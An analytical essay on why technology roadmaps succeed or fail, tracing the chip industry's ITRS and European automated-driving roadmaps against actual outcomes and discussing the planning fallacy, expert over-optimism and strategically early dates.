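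The leading companies may have lost interest because the cost of a chip factory rose much faster than the industry's sales. Kyu reports that the cost doubled about every four years and reached 14 billion dollars in 2015, while sales grew by 4.8 percent a year between 1996 and 2016. At those rates, over 20 years the cost of a factory rises 32-fold and sales rise 2.6-fold. One factory then costs about 12 times as large a share of the industry's sales, so far fewer companies can afford one.

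Around 2001, about two dozen companies had leading-edge factories. In 2016, only Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries were producing chips in volume with 14- or 16-nanometre processes, and GlobalFoundries stopped competing at the leading edge two years later. Many other firms stopped upgrading their factories or had TSMC make their chips.

With so few buyers, a supplier has little need for a public document to learn what its customers want, because it can ask them. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung each bought shares in ASML, the Dutch company that was developing extreme-ultraviolet machines, and agreed to pay part of its research costs. Private contracts like these serve the same purpose as a roadmap, but they also commit money, which the ITRS never did, and they keep the details from competitors. Revealing its general schedule may hurt a company with two rivals much more than one with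 20.

The remaining companies also wanted different things, so a single column of dates could no longer describe their plans. Intel needed nearly four years to move from its 14-nanometre process to the next one. TSMC kept introducing new processes for phone chips in smaller steps, and many in the industry regarded its "10-nanometre" process as only half a generation beyond Intel's 14-nanometre one. Memory makers were stacking cells in layers. From 2005 the ITRS had tried to cover this variety by adding a second direction of progress, called "More than Moore", for sensors, radio circuits and other functions that don't improve by shrinking.

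This explanation is an inference from the timing and the incentives, and other causes may have contributed. The editors had foreseen the physical limits, and a roadmap built around shrinking transistors was bound to lose some appeal as the shrinking slowed. Its successor, the IRDS, still includes tables but has far less influence over when the leading companies invest.

### When a forecast can fulfil itself

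The rise and decline of the chip roadmaps suggest that a forecast can be self-fulfilling only if companies' investments are complementary, meaning that each is worth much more if the others are made too. This gives the companies a reason to care about a common date. They must also have no easier way to coordinate than the roadmap, but by 2015 the leading chip makers had one.

Companies must also share a measure of progress. A supplier could design equipment for a half-pitch of 90 nanometres and check whether it worked. Once manufacturers chose their own node names, a supplier could no longer tell from the name "10 nanometres" what size of lines its machine would have to print.

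People have to understand the physics well enough to see a route to the target. Kyu points out that Dennard's scaling rules let the editors calculate what a smaller transistor would need and roughly when existing methods would fail. Those rules broke down for supply voltage, and the clock-speed forecasts then failed, even though companies had good reason to believe faster chips would come and spent heavily on them.

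Finally, somebody has to pay for the result. Chip makers could count on this for decades because programmers expected faster chips and wrote larger programs, which gave customers a reason to buy the chips. Schaller cites a Microsoft study in which Word grew from 27,000 lines of code in 1982 to about 2 million by the mid-1990s. The 450-millimetre wafer had a shared date and plenty of money behind it but did not meet this condition.

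When all four conditions hold, an accurate forecast is weak evidence of foresight. A company that announces a factory for 2028 and opens it on time has shown that it can build factories, but not that it can predict what its competitors will do or what the factory's chips will sell for. The chip makers' success with feature size was similar, because they could correct a delay by spending more, trying another method or redesigning the product. Their record reflects their control over feature size, so it gives little reason to trust their dates for things they couldn't control.

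## Automated driving: roadmap dates and what reached the road

Carmakers had fewer ways than chip makers to meet a date once work fell behind, because their dates also depended on traffic law, other road users and what drivers would pay for. ERTRAC expected automation to reach private cars in stages, first in motorway traffic jams, then on motorways at full speed, and finally on city streets. The first stage came about four years late in Europe, and private cars there have not reached the later ones. Driverless taxis, which the roadmaps scheduled for later or left out, have carried the public in the United States since 2020.

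### Four milestones in four editions

ERTRAC drew most of its dates as bars on charts and rarely repeated them in the text, so the exact year often depends on how one reads the edge of a bar. The 2015 dates are the firmest. A secondary account of the roadmaps of that period gives 2017 to 2018 for level 3 in traffic jams and 2020 to 2024 for level 4 on motorways. ERTRAC wrote in the 2015 edition that it expected the "market introduction of highly automated vehicles by 2020-2025", where "highly automated vehicles" covered both levels 3 and 4. *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving*, a research paper, cites the same edition for the suggestion that both levels could reach the road by 2020.

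| Milestone | 2015 edition | 2017 edition | 2019 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 in motorway traffic jams, up to 60 km/h | 2017 to 2018 | In the "upcoming decade" | In the "upcoming decade" | By 2030 |
| Level 3 on motorways, up to 130 km/h | About 2020 | In the "upcoming decade" | In the "upcoming decade" | By 2030 |
| Level 4 on motorways, up to 130 km/h | 2020 to 2024 | In the "upcoming decade" | In the "upcoming decade" | First uses by 2030, wide rollout in the 2030s |
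| Level 5, any trip on any road | By 2030 | Later, no date | Rough estimate only | Not by 2050 |

The two middle editions are worded much more loosely. In slides introducing the 2017 edition, ERTRAC (2017) promised a step-by-step increase from level 2 to level 4 "during the upcoming decade", and it used the same phrase in 2019. If the phrase means ten years from publication, the end of the period moved two years later between the 2017 and 2019 editions, a slippage of 1, but if it means the 2020s, the date didn't move.

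The forecast for level 5 slipped furthest. The 2015 chart ended in 2030 and included a fully automated private car. By 2017 ERTRAC described level 5 as something for "future deployment" and asked whether it was time to start the research. The 2019 chart had an open-ended column after 2030, and ERTRAC called the technology and maps needed for country roads "not yet foreseeable". In 2022 ERTRAC wrote that automated vehicles would still have limited operational design domains in 2050, and that a human might have to drive outside them. A level 5 car has no such limits, so this amounts to a forecast that level 5 will not exist by 2050.

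Between 2015 and 2022, the forecast date therefore moved from 2030 to some time after 2050, slipping by at least about 2.9 years per calendar year. The 2030 date was only a rough estimate, so the exact rate means little. But the expected wait grew from 15 years to more than 28, which a reader who followed only the motorway dates would not have noticed.

### The 2022 edition

In the 2022 edition, ERTRAC divided the plan into four kinds of road and three horizons: "Agenda 2030", "Outlook 2040" and "Vision 2050". The edition no longer has a chart of automation levels against years.

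| Kind of road | Uses planned for the period to 2030 | ERTRAC's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways and selected corridors | Level 3 in traffic jams and at up to 130 km/h; level 4 "auto-follow"; trucks between terminals | Probably the first place where the driver can hand over responsibility |
| Confined areas | Valet parking, depots and ports | Early use, because speeds are low and access is controlled |
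| Urban mixed traffic | Shuttles, deliveries, buses and taxis | Possible this decade in restricted applications |
| Rural roads | Mostly driver assistance | The biggest challenge |

This describes the capability better because it makes the operating conditions part of each milestone. Country roads, for instance, have oncoming traffic and speeds of up to 110 km/h in some countries, and they account for more than half of the EU's road deaths. The old charts put a car that could handle such roads under level 5 and gave it a single bar.

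The new dates are harder to score, however. A use listed under "Agenda 2030" may arrive in 2023 or 2030 without being late. ERTRAC expected the "fully industrialized rollout" of the main uses to centre on the 2030s, whereas the 2019 chart gave dates for technical readiness. The entry for level 4 motorway driving also changed. In the 2015 and 2019 versions, the car would drive itself from entrance to exit and overtake on the way, but the 2022 entry is called "safe auto-follow" and doesn't mention overtaking. Some of the slippage may therefore come from the changed definition.

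ERTRAC's vision for 2050 is modest by the standards of 2015. Nearly all vehicles on motorways could drive without immediate help from the driver, and most city buses, shuttles and delivery vehicles would drive themselves under the supervision of a control centre. On other roads, private cars would have only "very sophisticated supporting systems".

### Level 3 cars: approved, sold and withdrawn

Audi came closest to meeting the 2015 date. According to Fortune (2021), it planned to launch the world's first such system in its A8 saloon in 2017, gave up in 2020, and then expected to offer automated driving in a new model in 2025. Audi did not launch it in 2025 either.

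*Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) found only three companies that had brought level 3 to market. Honda was first, in Japan in 2021, with 100 leased cars. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada, and BMW launched in Germany in 2024. The German systems worked only in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. In 2025 Mercedes raised its limit to 95 km/h, but only when the car was following another vehicle.

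Mercedes then left its system out of the revised S-Class it presented in January 2026, because few customers had wanted the system and it was expensive to build. BMW dropped its version from the revised 7 Series the same year. Both companies turned to level 2 systems, which steer and brake in more places but require the driver to watch the road.

| Milestone | 2015 forecast | Outcome | Timing error |
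|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 in traffic jams | 2017 to 2018 | Japan 2021, Germany 2022 | +3 to +5 years |
| Level 3 at up to 130 km/h | About 2020 | 95 km/h in Germany in 2025; not 130 by 2026 | At least +6 years |
| Level 4 on motorways in private cars | 2020 to 2024 | Not on sale in Europe by 2026 | At least +2 to +6 years |
| Level 5 | By 2030 | Not yet due | Unresolved |

The German traffic-jam system took seven years from 2015 to arrive, instead of the forecast two or three, a waiting-time ratio of 2.3 to 3.5. That is worse than the 1.9 for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, even though the forecast was short-term.

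Very few cars with level 3 systems have been sold. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) sets out three scenarios, in which level 3 might reach 1 percent of new EU registrations before 2025, in 2025 or in 2030. The EU registers more than 10 million new cars a year, so 1 percent is over 100,000 cars. Even if every buyer of an S-Class, an EQS (the electric Mercedes with the same system) or a 7 Series had ordered the option, the total would have fallen far short of that, so only the 2030 date can still be met.

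### Delays from law, technology and demand

Legal barriers caused some of the delay. Germany changed its traffic law in 2017 to let drivers hand over to a level 3 system, but carmakers also needed approval for the vehicle, which depends on UN rules. The European Commission's *Roadmap on Highly Automated vehicles*, a discussion paper of January 2016, reported "no big legal obstacle" in EU legislation for the next step in automation. Its annex notes that the UN steering rule prohibited automated steering above 10 km/h, so a traffic-jam system that works up to 60 km/h could not be approved.

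The UN adopted a rule for level 3 systems in 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. Mercedes had approval by the end of that year and began selling its system in May 2022. If Audi's car was ready in 2017, the missing rule accounts for more than three years of the delay, and approval and launch took the remaining 16 months.

But that calculation assumes Audi was right that the car was ready. No authority had tested it against a level 3 standard, because none existed. Fortune attributes the industry's repeated delays to companies underestimating how hard it would be to bring the technology safely to market. The two causes are also connected, because regulators can't easily write safety requirements for a system that has driven very little in public. ERTRAC had warned in 2015 that unresolved legal issues were "an inherent bottleneck", so its task force knew about the problem when it drew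 a bar only two or three years away.

The law explains much less of the delay at higher speeds. Since January 2023, the UN rule has allowed level 3 systems to drive at up to 130 km/h and change lanes, but almost four years later no carmaker sells one in Europe that does so. Engineers tested the function on public motorways in 2019 and 2020 in the EU project L3Pilot. ERTRAC's 2019 definition accepts a prototype demonstrated in its operating environment, so by that definition level 3 on motorways arrived roughly on time, although as a product it is at least six years late.

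Automated driving is harder at higher speeds partly because the car travels farther before the driver takes over. The UN rule gives the driver at least 10 seconds to do so. In that time a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, and the system must handle everything that happens on the way. Hua and colleagues report that 10 seconds is often enough for a driver doing something undemanding, but that sudden obstacles or an absorbing task may require longer. They also cite studies in which people using a level 3 system slept or left the driver's seat when they were supposed to be ready to take over.

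Weak demand was the other difficulty. The German level 3 systems cost several thousand euros and worked only in some traffic on some roads. In 2023 carmakers sold about 2 million vehicles with level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and Hua and colleagues cite a forecast of 4.5 million for 2024. These cars offer much of the same comfort, and the manufacturer is not responsible for the driving. Since the withdrawals of 2026, weak demand has explained the absence of level 3 cars from German showrooms better than the law has.

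### What the Commission expected by 2020

In May 2018 the European Commission published a strategy in which it expected the first self-driving vehicles to be on sale by 2020 and commonplace by 2030. Its *STRIA Roadmap on Connected and Automated Transport* (2019) restates the expectations for 2020 in more detail, so they can be checked.

| Expected by 2020 | Outcome in Europe |
|---|---|
| Cars and trucks that drive themselves in specific motorway situations, at levels 3 and 4 | Cars only, in traffic jams, at level 3, from 2022 |
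| Convoys of electronically linked trucks | Trials, but no regular commercial service by 2026 |
| Cars that park themselves without a driver | One car park at Stuttgart airport, approved in 2022 |
| Low-speed urban shuttles at level 4, probably with human supervision | Many trials by 2020, with attendants on board |

Only the shuttles met the date, and they would have been late too if the Commission had not allowed for a human supervisor.

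The truck convoys failed for commercial reasons. In 2015, ERTRAC had recommended starting with trucks because driving close together would save 10 to 15 percent of their fuel, a "strong financial incentive". Daimler, the largest truck maker, tested convoys for several years and gave up on them in January 2019. The savings were smaller than expected, partly because trucks use extra fuel to close up again after a convoy breaks apart. The STRIA roadmap, completed that April, still lists truck convoys among the few uses with a real business case.

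The European Commission's *On the road to automated mobility* (2018) quotes a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) forecast that automated vehicles would make up 20 percent of global sales in 2025. Whether the forecast came true depends on which level of automation counts. Hua and colleagues put sales of cars with level 2 systems at 11.2 million in 2020, about 14 percent of all vehicles sold that year, and the number has risen since. The forecast almost certainly came true if level 2 counts as automated, but the true share was close to zero if only level 3 and above count.

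The European Parliament was more careful. A summary of its report on the strategy puts the arrival of levels 3 to 5 "only in 2020-2030". Level 3 arrived within that range, but a ten-year range for three very different capabilities is of little use to anyone planning a product.

### Targets in China and Japan

The STRIA roadmap reports that the Chinese government wanted 50 percent of new cars to have some driver assistance and low-level automated functions by 2020, and almost 80 percent by 2025. Level 2 systems alone were in about 15 percent of new passenger cars in China in 2020 and 63 percent in the first seven months of 2025. The targets also covered simpler assistance, so the share of cars that counted toward them may have been higher, and it is uncertain whether China met either target.

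A roadmap that the China Society of Automotive Engineers published in 2020 is easier to score. It called for levels 2 and 3 together to reach 50 percent of sales in 2025 and for level 4 to reach 20 percent in 2030. The industry beat the 2025 target, almost entirely with level 2 cars, but the 2030 target looks out of reach. China approved its first two level 3 models only in December 2025, and only for certain roads, at up to 80 km/h in Beijing and 50 km/h in Chongqing. Manufacturers were already making level 2 cars when the roadmap set its targets, whereas no private buyer could yet order a level 4 car. The chip roadmaps had a similar split between values with a known solution and values without one.

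Japan came close to meeting its date for level 3 automated driving. In April 2018, according to JAMA, the country's association of car manufacturers, the government outlined the legal changes needed for practical use of level 3 by 2020. The amended traffic law took effect in April 2020, Honda's car received approval that November, and the first customers had it in March 2021. There were only 100 cars, so level 3 had arrived only in a very narrow sense. The government had set a date for a change in the law, which it largely controlled, and one manufacturer was ready to use the new law.

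### Driverless taxis

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in suburban Phoenix in October 2020. Its rival Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. That year Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese internet company Baidu, received permission to charge for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing.

Growth was uneven. In summer 2023, Waymo and Cruise won permission for large-scale service in San Francisco. That October, a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California withdrew the company's permit. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

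| Service | Where | Fleet | Rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Six US metropolitan areas, early 2026 | About 2,500 cars | More than 400,000 paid rides a week |
| Apollo Go | 22 cities, mostly in China, late 2025 | More than 1,000 cars | About 250,000 driverless rides a week |

These are the companies' own figures, and Apollo Go's 22 cities include some where it was still testing. Both services operate at level 4. Each runs only in areas that its company has chosen and mapped, and staff at a remote centre can advise a car when its software can't determine how to proceed.

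Europe had no service of this size in 2026. Germany's parliament acted early, legalising commercial robotaxis in May 2021. The EU followed in 2022 with approval rules for fully automated vehicles, but limited each manufacturer to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. The UN's global regulation for automated driving came only in June 2026. The EU limit would have held back a company that wanted to build tens of thousands of cars, but it doesn't explain why nobody had put even a few hundred on German streets by 2026. European carmakers had no system ready, and the American and Chinese companies were focused on their home markets.

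In 2017 the British government wanted driverless cars on the road by 2021. In 2022 it moved the target to 2025, and in 2024, when Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act, it moved the target to 2026. In 2025 it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from 2026. Between 2017 and 2025 the target date moved back six years, a slippage of 0.75 years per year.

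### Why taxis came before the motorway pilot

The roadmaps expected automated driving to arrive on motorways before cities. The 2017 slides read "First Highway Autopilot then for Urban roads". The January 2015 roadmap from EPoSS, a European industry group for smart electronics, gave 2020 for level 3 at low speed, 2025 for high automation on motorways, and 2030 for self-driving cars in cities. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* reports that car and software executives surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey in 2021 still expected a level 4 motorway pilot by 2025 and urban robotaxis in Europe by 2030. When they were surveyed, Waymo's taxis had already been running without drivers for months.

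In the United States and China the order was reversed, with taxis driving themselves through ordinary city traffic years before anyone could buy a private car with a level 4 motorway pilot. Europe has neither on any significant scale, so we can't tell from its record which would come first there.

The forecasters' order was sensible, since a motorway has no crossings, pedestrians or oncoming traffic and the system therefore has less to process. In 2019 ERTRAC also expected private cars to lead because they sell in large numbers and "can afford to develop the necessary technologies". A carmaker would add sensors and computing power level by level, and customers would pay for each step. Slides by Connected Automated Driving (2019), an EU-funded information platform, describe a first version of the level 4 motorway pilot as the level 3 system "with slight updates".

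The same slides show why the last step is larger than that. The driver may be asleep and unable to take over, so the car needs backup power, backup data connections, new sensors and somewhere safe to stop. According to the slides, though, the first version might in extreme cases stop on the hard shoulder or in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on.

Stopping is much easier in a city. The distance a car needs to brake is

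d = v² / 2a

where v is its speed and a is the rate at which it slows down. With firm braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 19 metres from 50 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h. A city taxi that doesn't understand what it sees can stop within about four car lengths, and usually does little worse than annoy the drivers behind it. A motorway car must recognise a hazard almost seven times as far away. Waymo's own sequence supports this explanation. It did not open motorway trips to the public until November 2025, five years after its first driverless service.

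A taxi company can also choose where and when its cars operate. It can start with a few districts, map every street, suspend service in heavy snow and expand when it is satisfied. Hua and colleagues mention an Apollo Go licence in Shenzhen that covered 188 square kilometres, equivalent to a square less than 14 kilometres wide. A private buyer would be unlikely to pay for a car that drove itself only there, and would expect a motorway pilot to work across a continent. The taxis therefore needed level 4 automation in a much narrower range of places and conditions than the roadmaps described.

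Expensive equipment is also easier to justify in a taxi. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the sensors and computers cost 100,000 dollars and last five years. If a taxi gives 20 rides a day, that is less than 3 dollars for each of its 36,500 rides. If a private owner uses a motorway pilot for 100 hours a year, it is 200 dollars an hour. A taxi without a driver also saves on wages. According to a footnote in the Commission's 2018 strategy, the driver accounts for 60 percent of the cost of a ride-hailing service. This saving was large enough for investors to fund Waymo through years of losses.

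Law was probably a smaller factor in why automated taxis arrived before motorway pilots for private cars. The United States has no federal rule for automated driving systems, and more than 20 states allowed tests of level 4 vehicles, which helps explain why the taxis started there and not in Europe. But carmakers were similarly free to develop motorway pilots in those states.

EPoSS described an "evolutionary" path from driver assistance to the fully automated car and a "revolutionary" one that would lead there directly, using technology from robotics. ERTRAC summarised both in 2015, but its own charts mostly followed the evolutionary path. Its level 4 entries for cities that year were small vehicles on dedicated or adapted infrastructure, and buses. The charts showed a taxi that could go anywhere, only at level 5, but no taxi limited to one mapped city. ERTRAC added shuttles in mixed traffic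 that might work like taxis in 2019, and listed "taxi-like operations" last among five urban uses in 2022. The working group did not include the companies most likely to correct this emphasis on the evolutionary path.

Two of the three dates in the EPoSS roadmap were surprisingly accurate, if a capability counts as having arrived when it first appears anywhere in the world, in any vehicle. Low-speed level 3 driving arrived in 2021, a year later than forecast, and level 4 taxis began carrying the public on American motorways in 2025, as forecast. Self-driving cars arrived in cities up to ten years earlier than forecast. All three dates were wrong as forecasts of what private buyers in Europe could order.

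### Forecasts since the missed dates

Forecasters have since moved their dates later. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* reports that studies published before 2019 were more optimistic about levels 4 and 5 than later ones. Several older studies expected level 4 vehicles by 2025 and level 5 by the mid-2030s, whereas sceptics place level 5 after 2050. In Intertraffic's *Automated driving*, Joost Vantomme, who heads the European transport technology partnership ERTICO, recalls that 20 years earlier people expected driverless vehicles in 2010. The date then became 2020, and is now 2030 or "maybe even 2035". By this account, the expected date slipped by at least one year per year over two decades, but the account rests on one person's memory and doesn't specify which kind of vehicle people had in mind.

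In April 2025, the World Economic Forum published a timeline written with BCG. The Forum expects level 4 to account for only about 4 percent of new private cars sold worldwide in 2035, and large fleets of robotaxis to operate in 40 to 80 cities by then, mostly in China and the United States. This puts taxis ahead of private cars, the opposite of ERTRAC's order. The timeline is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's expectation that self-driving vehicles would be commonplace by 2030, unless "commonplace" refers to taxis in certain cities. The European scenarios are similar for private cars, with level 4 reaching 1 percent of new registrations in 2030, 2035 or 2040, depending on the scenario.

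The new dates could be too late. Waymo's paid rides rose from 200,000 a week in February 2025 to more than 400,000 a week in February 2026, and a taxi service can grow by adding cars and cities without waiting for private buyers. Forecasters who were wrong about motorway pilots may have become too cautious about automated driving in general. The later dates have more support for private cars, because the two German manufacturers that had sold level 3 cars stopped offering them within a year of the World Economic Forum's forecast.

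## Why published dates tend to come too early

Others besides ERTRAC's members also expected automated driving too soon. Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues compared the dates that companies had announced with those in research and government publications in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, using only forecasts for the United States or the whole world. They read 633 articles and reports in full, checked the sources cited for the dates, and ended with 67 original timelines from 43 publications. The company dates came from press releases and news stories up to September 2022.

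The median company forecast put private automated cars 4.5 years away (20 forecasts) and taxi and delivery services 3.5 years away (10 forecasts). The median in the research and government literature was about 6 years. Agrawal and colleagues judged that all the company forecasts of commercial availability whose dates had passed were wrong. They suggest that financial interests may have biased the companies' dates, intentionally or not.

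### Companies and researchers were about equally early

The verdict on the companies is slightly too harsh. In 2015 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, expected self-driving vehicles to be available in predefined areas by 2020, though not necessarily from Ford. Waymo was running a driverless taxi service in suburban Phoenix by that date. Agrawal and colleagues mark Ford's forecast as unmet, probably because they classed it under private cars, although the same table lists a Phoenix service in 2020.

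Some of the other forecasts eventually came true. Mercedes expected to have level 3 cars in 2020 and began selling them in Germany two years later. The review, which focuses on the United States, counts that forecast as not realised. In 2019 the start-up Aurora forecast that self-driving taxis would be on the road by 2024. That forecast fell due after the review and came true, although the taxis were Waymo's. Still, 17 of the 30 company forecasts for cars and taxis had fallen due by the end of 2021, and hardly any of them, apart from Ford's, could be said to have come true on time.

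The company forecasts are not a systematic sample either. Agrawal and colleagues found too many to collect them all, and they warn that their selection may be biased. Journalists prefer bold dates, and companies that announced no date can't be counted. The full table also includes forecasts about technology not tied to a particular product, for a total of 36. Tesla made six of these forecasts and missed them all.

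Company and researcher forecasts are also hard to compare because the two groups were often forecasting different things. Many forecasts in the literature are for level 5, a car that can drive anywhere. Agrawal and colleagues class most of the company forecasts as level 4 or 5, without saying which.

| Forecasts of commercial availability | Number | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, private cars | 20 | 4.5 years |
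| Companies, taxis and deliveries | 10 | 3.5 years |
| Literature, level 3 | 3 | 5 years |
| Literature, level 4 | 7 | 5 years |
| Literature, "level 4 or 5" | 9 | 4 years |
| Literature, level 5 | 8 | 13 years |

Excluding level 5, forecasts in the literature were about as optimistic as the companies' forecasts. Where a publication gave a range of years, the table uses the first year, which makes the literature's forecasts look somewhat more optimistic than they were. Researchers and officials had less to gain from an early date, so financial interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But their forecasts may not have been independent of the companies' dates. Agrawal and colleagues found a timeline in 100 articles, and in most of them it came from another source.

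### The planning fallacy

People tend to believe that their own project will go to plan even when they know most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. It can occur even when nobody benefits from an early date.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students close to finishing their theses to predict when they would hand them in, and to give best-case and worst-case dates.

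| Prediction | Average wait predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 days | 4 of 37 |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 11 of 37 |
| If everything went as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 18 of 37 |

The students who finished took 55.5 days on average, a waiting-time ratio of 1.6. The real delay was longer, because the average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Half the group missed even their worst-case dates.

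The predictions still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, so students who expected to take longer than others usually did. This kind of bias makes dates too early but mostly preserves the order of events.

In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while they made predictions. The students mostly described how they would do the work and seldom mentioned how long similar work had taken them before. When they explained past delays, they tended to blame unusual events unrelated to the new task. The bias disappeared when the experimenters told students to connect their past experience with the prediction.

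Students overestimated how long other people would take to finish a task. The planning fallacy therefore applies to people who forecast their own work, as most writers of industry roadmaps do. An outside observer with no plan to think through may instead predict dates that are too late.

Students writing theses are very different from an industry, but there is similar evidence from engineering. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long teams would take to overhaul power station equipment. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, reports that researchers have found it in many personal, academic and work tasks.

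New technology seems to make the errors larger. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a RAND study of 44 chemical plants that were the first of their kind. They cost more than twice the initial estimates, and a year after start-up about half of them produced less than 75 percent of their planned output. The owners, which included 3M and Texaco, had similar incentives when they built conventional plants but forecast those more accurately. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the difference to practice, since companies build conventional plants more often. These figures cover cost and output rather than dates, but chip makers were similarly better at forecasting the next feature size than a machine that nobody had yet built.

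### Experts on their own field

Experts can also be too optimistic about a whole field, including work that other people will do. The best evidence comes from Delphi surveys, in which organisers question experts in several rounds and show them the group's earlier answers. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) used a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998, in which participants rated their own knowledge of each topic.

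The more expert the participants considered themselves, the more optimistic they were. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. Tichy argues that top experts are personally involved in the technology and underestimate how hard it is to put it into practice and get people to use it. The bias was strongest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones, where technical difficulties are presumably smallest and practical difficulties matter more. The level 3 car fits this pattern, since German carmakers got it to work and then found that few customers wanted it.

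Tichy's finding mainly shows that top experts were more optimistic than other experts, because in 2002 it was too early to check most of the long-range forecasts from a 1998 survey. The top experts could have been right, because they knew more. Comparing the forecasts with what happened would settle this. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports an early check of this kind, in which contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast reviewed it after eight years. The forecasts looked over-optimistic and many contributors had become disillusioned with the whole project, but this was a single survey, judged partly by its own participants.

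Tichy recommends panels that mix specialists with people who know the field less well. ERTRAC's working group included several kinds of organisation, but nearly all of them worked on automated driving or had an interest in it.

### Dates that help to win something

An early date can also be deliberate. A company may announce one to attract investors or engineers, to discourage customers from buying a rival's product, or to persuade a government to change the rules sooner. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, calls this strategic misrepresentation.

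*Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes a dispute with Kahneman over why projects are late and expensive. In 2003 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo attributed this to honest optimism. Flyvbjerg objected that forecasters often "cook" their numbers to get a project started, and that this shouldn't be called a fallacy. Kahneman and Lovallo replied that Flyvbjerg expected experts to learn from past overruns, but that experts often don't. The two sides later agreed that both causes operate. Honest optimism should dominate when little is at stake, and deliberate distortion should explain more of the error as money and political pressure increase.

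Some direct evidence comes from a consultant who told Flyvbjerg about asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". In a British study, a planner said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

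A comparison of rail and road projects gives more systematic evidence about incentives. In many countries, rail projects compete for national grants, whereas road agencies receive a block of money to divide among their projects. Rail planners therefore have more to gain from an optimistic forecast. Rail forecasts overestimated passenger numbers by about 100 percent on average, while road forecasts had no such bias. In a study of 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" appeared as a main cause of error for 25 percent of rail projects and for none of the road projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues caution that planners also get more practice with roads, so incentives may not explain the whole difference.

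They combine practice and incentives to predict which kind of error to expect:

| | Incentives favour accuracy | Incentives favour a flattering forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, clear feedback | Weather forecasts: little bias | Release dates for video games: mostly strategic |
| Rare or unclear feedback | Small firms run by their owners: mostly honest optimism | Rail projects: both |

Announced release dates for video games are the closest comparison to a company's announcement of a self-driving car. Large publishers release many games and so have plenty of chances to learn how long development takes, yet they keep announcing dates they miss. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this to publishers trying to stop customers from buying competitors' games in the meantime.

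Automated driving belongs in the bottom right corner because nobody had ever finished a level 4 car, so there was no experience to learn from, and companies were competing for capital and engineers. But at least some of them believed their own dates. Ford planned to have level 4 vehicles in production for taxi services by 2021 and invested heavily in the software company Argo AI, spending much more than it would have needed for publicity alone. It took a loss of 2.7 billion dollars when it gave up in 2022.

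### A roadmap that was also a funding request

ERTRAC's 2015 roadmap ends with a request for research money in the form of four draft proposals for the EU's 2016 and 2017 research programme.

| Proposed project | Funding requested |
|---|---|
| Technical and safety framework for automated driving | €15 million |
| Level 3 functions, with a large road trial across borders | €20 to 30 million |
| Large demonstration of automated urban transport alongside existing public transport | No amount given |
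| Convoys of trucks from different makers, and self-driving trucks | €15 million |

The three stated amounts total between 50 and 60 million euros. The proposals also appear on the roadmap's charts as steps that lead to regulation and then to industrial production. The dates therefore depended partly on the money, although readers who looked only at the bars for each type of car would not have known this.

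To support its case, ERTRAC opens with estimates of up to 71 billion euros in economic impact and a world market of 44 million automated vehicles by 2030, and warns that Europe could develop the technology only for others to produce it. These arguments are more persuasive if the market is close, but a public body has little reason to pay for research on something that companies are about to sell anyway. A group that wants research funds therefore does best with a date soon enough to generate excitement but late enough that the technology still needs public support.

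Nothing in the document shows that anyone moved a date to obtain money. But its schedule looks tight, because the traffic-jam system was due in 2017 or 2018, and a large international trial funded from the 2016 and 2017 budgets could hardly have finished by then. Either carmakers didn't need the trial for their first product, or the task force hadn't compared the two dates closely.

### When a committee cannot agree on another date

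A committee can publish a date that most of its members consider too early, without any of them being biased or dishonest. Suppose a draft roadmap says 2010, and nine experts privately expect different dates, one for each year from 2010 to 2018. The chair asks whether the group can agree on a better date. Each later date has only one supporter, so 2010 stays, although eight of the nine experts think it is too early and the median estimate is 2014.

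The experts can disagree and still settle on a date if the chair has them vote on a delay one year at a time. Eight would vote for the first year, seven for the second, six for the third and five for the fourth. The vote on a fifth year would fail, leaving the date at 2014. In 1994 the chip makers kept their existing pace because they couldn't agree on how a slowdown would go. They could have settled the matter with a series of votes like this, or by taking the median of their private estimates.

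Dividing the work among groups has a similar effect, because their chances of finishing on time multiply, as they do for suppliers. If five independent groups each give a date they have an even chance of meeting, all five parts will be ready on time only about 3 percent of the time, even though every group has forecast honestly.

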